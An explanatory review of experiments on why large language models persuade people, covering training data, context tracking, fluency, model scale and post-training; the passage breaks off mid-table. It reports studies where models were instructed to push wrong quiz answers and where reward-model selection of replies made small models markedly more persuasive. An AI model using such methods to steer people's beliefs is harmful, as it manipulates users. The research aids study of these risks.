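# Why Large Language Models Can Be Persuasive: Training Data, Context Tracking and Fluent Generation

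## The usual explanations and how persuasion is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models. People who talk for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for a position tend to shift their stated opinions towards that position. Researchers have measured such shifts on subjects including immigration policy, vaccination, conspiracy theories and charitable giving.

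Persuasion in this research includes both honest argument and manipulation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define it as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. They add that honest persuasion and manipulation often can't be sharply separated, because a persuader can mislead just by choosing which facts to mention.

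Researchers have firmly established that these conversations change opinions, but they are less sure why. Each of the usual explanations concerns a different part of how a model comes to write an argument.

### How a model produces an argument

Developers build a model in two main stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues,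 2025) lists about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text for Meta's Llama 3 models. A collection of that size includes editorials, sermons, advertisements and forum arguments, along with the facts that people cite in them.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into a usable assistant by training it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding it for replies that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For the second method, they often train a separate reward model to score replies so that a person doesn't have to judge each one. Developers could also use these methods to train for something other than helpfulness, for example by rewarding replies that change people's minds.

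Once in use, the model works from its context window, the text it can take into account when it writes. The window holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any information about the user that the operator has added. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If *c* is the context and *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the reply is P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *c*, *w*₁, *w*₂), and so on to the last token. Many recent models generate intermediate reasoning in the same way before they answer.

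Suppose a model has been instructed to argue for lower speed limits in towns, and the user has objected that her drive to work would take longer. The instruction and the objection are both in the context window. When the reply has reached "Driving two miles at 20 miles an hour instead of 30 will add only", the most probable continuation is "two minutes". The reply addresses her objection because the model calculates the probabilities from text that includes it.

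### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first explanation is training data, which Jones and Bergen say could help in two ways. A model could learn the techniques of persuasive writing, such as its forms of argument and emotional language. It could also learn facts, including obscure ones, and the standard replies to views that most people have never had to answer. If this explanation is right, models trained on more text should be more persuasive.

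That prediction is hard to test because developers tend to increase the amount of text and the size of the model together. Researchers often rank models by compute, the total amount of calculation in pretraining. For the open models in the list by Hackenburg and colleagues, compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the ranking mixes model size with the amount of text. Some pairs in the list allow a cleaner comparison. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama3-8B are nearly the same size, but the first was trained on 4 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion. However, they come from different companies and were trained on different text.

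The second explanation is context tracking. A model can fit each reply to the person and to what that person has just written, whereas a human campaigner with a leaflet gives everyone the same message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experiments, lists personalization and interactive conversation among the main reasons these systems should persuade well. If context tracking matters, giving the model personal data about the user should make it more persuasive, and a dialogue should persuade more than a static message, a single text that the reader cannot answer. The second prediction is a weaker test because a dialogue also contains more text and takes more of the user's time, and either could make it more persuasive without any tracking.

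The third explanation is fluency. Models can immediately write clear, grammatical, well-ordered prose on any subject, which most people cannot do. If fluency makes models persuasive, better prose should persuade more when the facts are held fixed. A test needs this control because a model that writes better usually also supplies more and better facts. Once readers can follow an argument without effort, further polish may not make it more persuasive. Fluency would then explain why a good model persuades more than a very poor one, but not why one good model persuades more than another.

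Experiments have since suggested two rival explanations: the number of factual claims in a conversation and the way people behave towards a machine. The first overlaps with the three older explanations. Training data, for instance, might matter only because it supplies claims.

### The standard experiment

Most of the recent evidence comes from one experimental design, and the *Levers* experiments are a simple example. Adults in the UK first rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned either to talk with a model instructed to argue for a set position or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final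 ratings.

In an invented example, participants rate their agreement with the statement that towns should lower their speed limits. The treated group's average rises from 40 before the conversation to 52 after it, while the control group's rises from 40 to 42. The effect is (52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points (pp). The control group moved two points without hearing any argument, because people answer a little differently the second time or think the question over. Without a control group, a researcher would attribute all 12 points to the model.

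Random assignment makes the 10 pp a causal estimate. Because chance decides who talks to the model, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and traits nobody measured. They will never match perfectly, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, here perhaps 8 to 12 pp, to show how much chance could have moved the estimate.

Researchers can test an explanation in the same way. For example, they could add a third group whose model also receives each user's age, party and stated reasons. If this group ends at 53, its effect is 11 pp, so the personal data contributed 1 pp. In an ablation, researchers instead remove an ingredient, such as factual evidence, and measure how much of the 10 pp effect remains.

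These numbers are easy to misread. An average of 10 pp could mean that everyone moved ten points or that a few people moved much more. Papers also report relative gains, so a change from 10 to 12 pp becomes "20% more persuasive" although opinion moved by only two more points. Control groups differ too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral subject, which rules out chatting with a machine as the explanation for a shift in answers. Most studies measure opinion only once, straight after the conversation. The *Levers* team went back to participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. At that rate, a 10 pp effect would shrink to about 4 pp.

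### Why ratings and correlations are weaker evidence

A simpler method is to show people a text and ask how convincing it seems. Noels and colleagues treat these ratings as proxies for persuasion, because a reader can admire an argument without changing their opinion. Ratings can also change when behaviour doesn't. In one experiment they review, by Böhm and colleagues, readers who were told that advice came from an AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

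Ratings may not show which of two messages works better, even if, as defenders of ratings argue, people who find a message convincing tend to change their minds more. Suppose two messages have three readers each. The readers of message A rate it 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and their opinions shift by 4, 8 and 12 points respectively. The readers of message B rate it 2, 3 and 4, and their opinions shift by 6, 10 and 14 points. Within each group, readers who give higher ratings shift more. But a researcher choosing by average rating would pick A, which scores 4 against B's 3, even though B has the larger average effect, 10 points against 8.

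The dispute over ratings is still open. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which itself relied on ratings, cites newer randomized work by Ma and colleagues in support of using ratings. In that work, advertisements against vaping that people rated as more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Ratings may be a fair guide to whether some kinds of message persuade, but they remain a poor basis for deciding why a message works.

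Correlations between features of a text and changes of opinion have a different weakness, which an otherwise careful experiment illustrates. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a chat partner tried to persuade them to choose one of two answers, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9% of the time. The experiment assigned partners at random, so the 7.6-point gap is sound causal evidence that Claude was more persuasive.

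The cause of the gap is less certain. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, and the humans wrote 14. Claude also used longer sentences, harder vocabulary and more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues estimated statistically how much of the gap each of several features explained, and maximizers accounted for the most, about 1.5 points. But the study did not assign maximizers at random, so their effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that set Claude's messages apart. Liu and colleagues caution that these words may stand in for features they did not measure. Their second study supports that caution, because DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, used maximizers more often than Claude but persuaded less. Settling the question would require instructing the same model to use maximizers with a randomly chosen half of the participants and avoid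 them with the rest.

### Models against humans: the 2025 meta-analysis

Many experiments compare language models with human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pooled the studies that made this comparison directly. It included seven studies from 112 distinct records, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates.

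| What participants did | Model | Format | Estimates | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a quiz with a persuader in the chat (an earlier version of the experiment by Liu and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Dialogue | 1 | 708 |
| Discussed politics | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Dialogue | 2 | 8,411 |
| Debated political issues | GPT-4 | Dialogue | 2 | 600 |
| Read stories about health | GPT-4 | Single text | 2 | 734 |
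| Read propaganda | GPT-3 | Single text | 1 | 4,116 |
| Read messages in favour of vaccination | GPT-3 | Single text | 2 | 1,245 |
| Read arguments about policy | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Single text | 2 | 1,608 |

On average, models and humans were about equally persuasive. The pooled difference (Hedges' *g*) was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If that standard deviation is 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, 0.02 is half a point.

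Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation around the average reflects differences between the studies rather than chance. They tested whether the language model, the topic or the format explained these differences. None had a statistically significant effect on its own, though with 12 estimates only a large effect could have been detected. When they put all three into one statistical model, dialogues did better than single texts by 0.49, health topics did better than politics by 0.22, and GPT-4 did better than Claude by 0.24.

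The combined model also put GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4, by 0.22, which is a reason to distrust it. As the table shows, all the Claude studies used dialogue and all the GPT-3 studies used single texts. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its dialogues were about politics while its texts were about health. The apparent advantage of dialogue therefore rests on a comparison between two GPT-4 studies, corrected for topic using the GPT-3 texts. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may overfit, capturing chance features of the seven studies instead of a general pattern. The two vaccination estimates are also ratings of how effective a message seemed, not measurements of opinion change.

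The finding of parity also reflects older systems. The search for studies closed in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were released before or alongside the first ChatGPT. In newer trials, AI has been more persuasive than humans. In the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, it beat both laypeople and expert human persuaders. Those trials used mostly later models, in live conversation, with instructions to argue from information.

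## Fluent writing: 24 models arguing the same ten issues

If fluent writing makes language models persuasive, models that write badly should persuade less than models that write well. A good test needs models ranging from barely coherent to polished, all arguing for the same positions at about the same length. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024). Their final version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), has the same data and more cautious conclusions.

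### How the experiment worked

The team chose 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. A family is one developer's set of models in several sizes, usually trained on the same or similar text. These models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The team added two commercial models then among the best available, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Neither company had published its model's size, so the team assumed 300 billion parameters for each and checked that larger guesses gave similar results.

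Developers post-train their models in different ways, which could have distorted the comparison, so the team started from base models and fine-tuned all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. The examples covered many kinds of task and did not train the models to persuade. This training seems to have been enough, because in a pilot with 2,325 people the team found no significant difference between a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned this way and the version Meta had tuned with its own extensive procedures.

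Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, for a total of 720. The positions, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, included abolishing the electoral college, letting convicted felons vote and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 25,982 US adults and randomly assigned each to one issue. About three quarters read an AI message, 5% read a message by human researchers, and 20%, the control group, read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with the position on four 0-to-100 scales. Nobody gave a rating beforehand, so the persuasive effect is the difference between the readers' average and the control group's, adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge. The sample leaned liberal, Democratic and female. The team thought this might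 inflate all the effects, but saw little reason for it to change the comparison between large and small models.

### How much size added

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 pp, with a confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. Larger models were more persuasive, by 1.26 pp for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. For two models with *N*₁ and *N*₂ parameters, the predicted difference in their effects is

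1.26 × ln(*N*₂ / *N*₁).

The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a model with ten times the parameters should be about 2.9 pp more persuasive, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 4.3 pp. Returns diminish because each further gain of the same size requires a larger increase in parameters. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters requires 63 billion more and should add about 2.9 pp, while the next 2.9 pp requires another 630 billion.

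The pattern held when the team left out the smallest model, Pythia-70M, which often wrote incoherent or off-topic text, and when they allowed for differences between model families. But it varied by issue. Messages about affirmative action had small effects, and extra model size added little. Messages about privatising veterans' healthcare had larger effects and gained more from model size.

The formula predicts a gap in persuasiveness of about 4.7 percentage points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with the assumed 300 billion. Yet neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which can run on a good home computer.

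This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that Qwen and Claude did equally well. Fourteen small models shared a quarter of the people who read AI messages, so only about 350 people read Qwen's, compared with about 2,400 for Claude's. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two averages is uncertain by nearly 3 points in either direction. The experiment could have missed a real 2-point lead for Claude, but it would probably have detected a lead of 4.7 points, which suggests that Qwen did better than its size predicts. Even so, Qwen's result is probably partly luck, because it stands out for doing well among fourteen small models.

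The 2024 version described the pattern as a "log scaling law" and predicted an "imminent ceiling" on the gains from size. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a logarithmic curve never levels off. The 2025 version compared several curves and found that a log-logistic curve fit best. This curve is S-shaped when size is on a logarithmic scale, and it flattens at the top. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would gain only 1.25 pp.

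A power law predicts gains of perhaps as much as 5 pp over the same range, and it fitted the data only slightly worse. When the team left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.51 for the power law. The team had not preregistered this comparison, meaning they had not publicly committed to it before collecting the data. The evidence that returns diminish is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a ceiling.

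The team also tested the amount of pretraining text as a predictor of persuasiveness, and it was far less useful than the number of parameters. This is only weak evidence against the training-data explanation, because models in the same family had mostly learned from the same text, which left few different amounts to compare.

### Task completion

To find out why larger models persuaded more, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message a task completion score from 0 to 3. A message earned one point if its spelling, punctuation and grammar were mostly correct, one if it was mostly about the assigned issue, and one if it mostly argued for the assigned side. Two of the researchers rated 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgments. GPT-4 agreed with the human ratings 96% of the time, so the team used it to score all the messages.

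Models seemed to persuade only above a threshold on this score. The team estimated that models averaging 2 or less did not persuade at all. Persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both had perfect scores.

Larger models also tended to have higher task completion scores, so the team estimated the effect of size again while controlling for that score. This amounts to comparing large and small models that did the task equally well. The advantage of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while the score still predicted persuasiveness. The simplest interpretation is that extra parameters made models more persuasive by making them reliably coherent and relevant, and that models which were already coherent and relevant had little more to gain from size.

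That interpretation is uncertain. The team did not preregister this analysis either, and they did not assign task completion at random. A model that reliably completes the task probably differs from a poor one in other ways too. For example, it may know more facts, and the team did not measure the number of factual claims. In the 2024 version, they wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage. In the 2025 version, they wrote only that it may do so, and warned that the score could be a proxy for something they had not measured.

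The score is also an imperfect measure of fluency, because only one of its three points concerns the quality of the writing. A model can lose the other two however well it writes. Suppose a fluent model argues for the wrong side in a quarter of its messages, and each message moves readers 8 percentage points towards the side it argues for. The model's average effect towards the assigned position is then 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4 percentage points, and its task completion score is 2.75. A model with the same prose that always argued for the right side would have an effect of 8 percentage points and a score of 3. Mistakes like these could explain some of the steep rise near the top of the scale, and that part of the rise would reflect how well models follow instructions rather than how well they write.

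The legibility point is also coarse. A message earns it by being mostly correct, so competent and excellent prose score the same. The two frontier models' perfect scores show that they had stopped making basic mistakes, but not whether even better writing would have persuaded more people.

### Features that predicted nothing

Other measurements relate more directly to writing quality. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded each message's length, reading difficulty, and proportions of moral and emotional words. They also measured vocabulary variety with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. None of these features significantly predicted how persuasive the models were.

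Some messages worked much better than others. The effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 pp, while models of the same size differed from one another by only about 1 pp. Which message a person read therefore mattered more than which of two similar-sized models had written it. Despite this variation, these simple measures of style did not help explain why some models persuaded more than others.

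The result for length is the least informative, because the prompts asked every model for about 200 words. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) analyses discussions in which one person posts an opinion and others reply at whatever length they choose. In these discussions, length was the strongest positive predictor of whether a reply persuaded people, with an odds ratio of 1.46. An odds ratio above 1 means that the odds of persuasion rise with the feature. Replies that added content missing from the original post also did better, with an odds ratio of 1.15. These are correlations, and a longer reply has room for more arguments and evidence, so readers may not be responding to length itself.

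### Whether easier prose persuades more

Psychologists have a more specific reason to expect good writing to persuade. People tend to treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which participants judged the truth of statements printed on a white background, some in black and others in a hard-to-read yellow. They judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, but judged the black ones true more often, whether or not they were actually true. The experiment varied the colour of the text but not the claims, so it is evidence that ease of reading can affect belief by itself.

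*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* reviews 30 experiments on effects of this kind. In one, people judged sayings more accurate when they rhymed. In another, people who read exercise instructions in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it.

Most of this research concerns how short texts look or sound, and much of it measures judgments of truth rather than changes of opinion. If the same principle applies to political argument, simpler prose should be more persuasive. But language models often write prose that is harder to read than people's, and this does not seem to make them less persuasive.

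In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) examined arguments from an Anthropic experiment. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it by either Claude 3 Opus or a person, and then rated their agreement again. One of the 56 claims was that companies should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. Claude and the human writers were about equally persuasive.

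Carrasco-Farré measured grammatical complexity with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of US schooling that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Claude's arguments averaged 13.26, compared with 12.16 for the human arguments. If the words were the same length, that gap would amount to about three extra words per sentence.

Carrasco-Farré measured vocabulary with perplexity, defined here as 2 to the power of *H*. *H* is the entropy of the words in a text, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the text made up by each distinct word *i*. A text that used 100 different words equally often would have a perplexity of 100. Claude's arguments averaged 111.39 and the human ones 102.69, so Claude used a slightly wider range of words.

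Claude also used more moral language, averaging 12.09 moral terms per argument compared with 9.91 in the other set. Words such as "suffering", "dignity" and "protect" were much more common in its arguments. The two sets had almost the same emotional tone, with sentiment scores of 1.00 and 0.98.

These differences are probably real, though somewhat less certain than the published statistics imply. The dataset contains 672 responses to Claude (56 claims × 4 prompts × 3 readers), so the analysis appears to count each text three times. Correcting this would widen the confidence interval for the reading-grade gap, but the interval would still exclude zero.

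Carrasco-Farré cautions that the comparison does not establish a causal link between these differences in style and persuasion. Complex sentences might have made Claude less persuasive while moral language offset the effect. The gap of one school grade is also small, and a formula based on the length of words and sentences is a rough guide to how easily people can follow an argument. It ignores how well the argument is organised, which may matter more than word length.

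Claude's harder style also depended partly on its prompt. When told to write as an expert in persuasion, it produced arguments with about the same reading grade as the human ones. These results, and the lack of any link between reading difficulty and persuasion across the 24 models, give little support to the idea that models persuade because their prose is especially easy to read.

### Words of certainty

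A model might also persuade by sounding confident. The main evidence is the quiz experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed paid human persuaders by 7.6 points. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) first reported the experiment in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, which they later revised and retitled.

Each participant in that experiment answered ten questions, with up to three minutes for each. Some questions were trivia, some asked about events in the next two weeks, and others offered an invented alternative, such as whether the Inca or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" had lacked a written language. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer, succeeding 45.7% of the time compared with 35.4% for the humans. When they argued for the right answer, the rates were 88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for the humans. People who took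 the quiz alone already got about 70% of the answers right, which left less room for anyone to help them.

Claude's messages were much harder to read than the humans', averaging a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 8.2 against 3.5. Schoenegger and colleagues first suggested that Claude's more sophisticated, information-dense style might signal expertise. They later used a mediation analysis to test five features: word count, emotional tone, hedges such as "maybe", maximizers such as "absolutely", and boosters, which strengthen a claim less than maximizers do. They estimated that maximizers explained about 1.5 points of the lead.

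To qualify as a mediator, a feature had to differ between Claude's messages and the humans' and also predict whether quiz takers complied. Multiplying these two associations gives the part of Claude's lead that might pass through the feature. Word count qualified when the researchers tested it alone, but when they tested all five features together, only maximizers qualified.

This result is plausible because earlier research has found a "confidence heuristic", a tendency to assume that people who sound confident know more. Confidence can backfire when a speaker turns out to be wrong, and Claude's lead over the humans did shrink during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly one point with each further question. The decline came from Claude's attempts to promote wrong answers, while people remained just as willing to follow it towards right ones.

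The statistical evidence is weaker. Schoenegger and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the combined contribution of all five features was only marginally significant. Their comparison with DeepSeek v3 also shows that such words may do little to determine overall persuasiveness. DeepSeek's wording, especially its heavy use of maximizers and boosters, predicted an advantage of about 3.2 points over the humans, but unmeasured differences outweighed this, and DeepSeek was no more persuasive than the humans overall.

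The 2026 debater study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a more demanding test, because the AI's lead was large and the people it faced included expert persuaders. The AI systems persuaded more than the humans did while using fewer maximizers and boosters, which suggests that absolute language is not the general source of AI's advantage. They also used fewer hedges, which might have made them sound surer, but adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce their lead.

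Both results could be right in their own settings. A quiz taker with three minutes, two possible answers and no permission to search the web may have little to go on except how sure the other party sounds. In the debater study, people discussed political issues at length with models instructed to argue from information, so they had much more than tone to judge. Words of certainty may help a model in some situations, but they do not explain why AI out-persuaded the humans in the larger study.

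### What fluency contributes

The 24 models are now outdated. Developers have replaced GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus several times since the spring of 2024, and most of the smaller models were modest even by that year's standards. None of the 24 was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which the researchers had chosen because they had worked in an earlier experiment. By 2026, newer models were beating champion debaters in conversation. Better task completion probably doesn't explain that change, since the best models of 2024 already had perfect task completion scores.

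The experiment also tested only single messages of about 200 words, written by models that knew nothing about their readers and had no special training in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of roughly 12 percentage points under these conditions and noted that training a model to persuade might raise it. They also thought that larger models might have abilities that such short texts could not reveal. The later experiment with 19 models tested this possibility in conversations.

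Within those limits, the most useful finding about fluency is that models need a basic level of competence to persuade. Those that could not reliably write a coherent message for the assigned side persuaded nobody. A 7-billion-parameter model with a little general training already met that threshold in 2024, so anyone can produce persuasive political messages cheaply. Above the threshold, better writing appears to make a static message little more persuasive. Easier reading, richer vocabulary and more emotional language did not account for the differences between the 24 models. Better writing may still have some effect, because none of these experiments gave readers the same political argument in both plain and polished prose.

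## Training: model size against later training in 19 models

Nearly all the models in the single-message experiment had the same light post-training, so the experiment could not measure how much developers' own, much heavier post-training adds to persuasiveness. The *Levers* experiments tested 19 models, including several that their developers had post-trained, in live conversations.

They also help to separate the kinds of training data that might explain why models can be persuasive. Pretraining text contains facts and examples of argument. Developers can then fine-tune the model on further examples, or use human preference data, which record which replies people liked or which ones changed their minds. They use both to steer a model that has already learned the facts and arguments.

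### The three experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three survey experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, and *Science* published the results in December 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once. All the participants used Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

| Experiment | Responses | Models | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
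| December 2024 to January 2025 | 29,560 | Ten open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families, two Qwen models post-trained by their developer, and GPT-4o | Compare models of different sizes |
| March to April 2025 | 27,605 | Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion parameters, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Test post-training for persuasion |
| April to May 2025 | 19,812 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | Compare recent commercial models |

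Participants rated one political issue before and after the conversation and also explained their view in writing. The team randomized which model each participant talked to, which of eight persuasion strategies the model's instructions contained, and whether the model received information about the participant. The comparison of model sizes used ten issues from opinion polls. The rest of the study used another 697, which the team compiled from polls and a list written by GPT-4o, then filtered by hand. With so many issues, the results are unlikely to depend on a few topics on which people are easily persuaded.

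Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned a conversation, and the rate may have differed slightly between groups. The main results held when the team assumed that none of these people had changed their minds, and when it weighted the comparison of model sizes to match the UK population by age, sex and education.

### Giving open models the same post-training

As in the experiment with 24 models, *Levers* used uniform post-training for its open models so that differences between developers' methods would not distort the comparison. Each model trained on the same 100,000 general conversations, none of which taught persuasion. Any remaining differences between these models should come from pretraining.

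The results for Qwen1.5-72B show how much this precaution matters. The team tested the model twice, once with the team's own uniform tuning and once as post-trained by its developer, Alibaba. Both versions had the same number of parameters and the same amount of pretraining text, but the team's version moved opinion by 6.3 pp and Alibaba's by 8.7 pp.

Among the uniformly tuned models, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 pp to the persuasive effect, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.25. For two models that used *C*₁ and *C*₂ units of compute, the predicted difference is

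1.83 × log₁₀(*C*₂ / *C*₁).

The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, used about 50 times the compute of the one with 8 billion. The formula predicts a gap of 3.1 pp between them. The measured gap was 3.5 pp in the first experiment and 2.2 pp in the second, which tested the same two sizes.

Both Llama models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so the amount of text cannot explain the gap. Knowledge still could, because a larger model can retain more facts from the same text. A larger model can also follow a conversation better and write better, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of these three advantages.

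Comparing models of similar size trained on different amounts of text comes closer to isolating the text's effect. The formula predicts that Llama3-8B, which had more text, should lead Qwen1.5-7B by about 1.2 pp, but the two were almost equal, at 5.2 pp for Llama and 5.4 pp for Qwen. Among the larger models, Llama3-70B had five times as much text as Qwen1.5-72B and was 1.7 pp more persuasive, a slightly larger lead than the formula predicts. Llama's average lead across the two pairs is about 0.7 pp, give or take about 1.1 pp. These results are compatible with extra text helping as much as the formula implies, or not at all.

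The gains from scale may also shrink as models get larger. Persuasive effects rose from 1.2 pp for the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, to 7.4 pp for the one with 32 billion. The largest Llama model used nearly 50 times as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but reached only 8.7 pp. A flexible curve predicted the results of left-out models somewhat better than a straight line did, but the team kept the line because they judged the improvement too uncertain. The earlier single-message experiment showed a similar flattening.

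### Commercial models and the two versions of GPT-4o

Hackenburg and colleagues pooled all the models without special training in persuasion and found a gain of 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute (interval 1.07 to 2.13). They had preregistered this pooled estimate, but not the separate estimates for open models and for models that their developers had post-trained.

Among the developers' own versions, the slope was only 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes the pooled slope, so size may still have had an effect that the experiments couldn't detect among models that differed in so many other ways. The sizes are also uncertain. OpenAI and xAI do not publish them, so the team used outside estimates and based its figure for GPT-4.5 on remarks by industry insiders.

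Estimated size predicted little about how persuasive individual models were. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both moved opinion by about 8.5 pp, although GPT-4o had used perhaps 15 times as much compute. In the third, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) and Grok-3 (9.1 pp), both of which the team believed to be several times larger.

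The March version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the August version, which reached 8.6 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues put the gap at 3.50 pp and attribute it to post-training, because they believe the two versions are the same size. They contrast it with the predicted gains from using more compute than the best models did, which are 1.59 pp for ten times as much and 3.19 pp for a hundred times as much.

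The 3.50 pp gap is an average over all the conditions in the third experiment, including conversations in which a reward model helped to choose the replies. Between the two versions as OpenAI supplied them, the gap was slightly smaller, at 3.15 pp, with an interval from 2.32 to 3.99. That is still about twice the predicted gain from tenfold compute, but it only matches the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase. Attributing the gap to post-training is an inference, because outsiders cannot see everything OpenAI changed between the two versions. The Qwen comparison supports this inference, because the team knew the model's size and the amount of training text, and post-training still made a difference of 2.4 pp.

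The forecast for larger models is less well supported than the gap because it extends the pooled slope to future commercial models, a group in which the team found no reliable slope.

### Training models to persuade

OpenAI and Alibaba presumably did not design their post-training to change political opinions. *Levers* also tested training designed to do this, using conversations from the first experiment, which had measured how far each person's opinion moved.

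In one method, the team fine-tuned open models to imitate the most successful of those conversations. In the other, the persuading model drafted several replies at each turn, and a reward model predicted how persuasive each would be, given the conversation so far. The participant saw only the reply with the highest prediction.

Choosing replies with a reward model added 2.32 percentage points (interval 1.89 to 2.75) in the two open Llama models, on top of an average effect of 7.3 points. Imitation added 0.26 points (interval −0.17 to 0.69), so it may have had no effect. Combining the two methods worked no better than the reward model alone.

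The reward model increased persuasion without changing the persuading model's parameters, and so without adding to its knowledge. The whole gain came from selecting, among replies the model could already produce, the ones more likely to change a mind. The selected replies contained slightly more factual claims, which may partly explain why they worked.

Imitation may have failed because some conversations succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote. Some people change their opinion a lot because they held it loosely, and a model that copies their conversations copies many sentences that contributed nothing. The reward model learned from both successful and unsuccessful conversations, so it could learn how they differed. The experiment did not test this explanation.

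The small Llama model gained most, rising from 5.9 to 9.0 pp. The paper's headline claim that post-training made a model 51% more persuasive comes from this gain. With help from the reward model, a system small enough to run on some laptops did at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 pp in the same experiment. The large Llama model gained 2.1 pp, or 28%, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

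Commercial models gained less from the reward model, which added an average of 0.63 percentage points across two experiments and nothing measurable in the second experiment alone. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily post-trained models write more uniform replies, which would give the reward model less varied replies to choose from.

| What changed | Change in persuasive effect | 95% interval |
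|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, open models with uniform post-training | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
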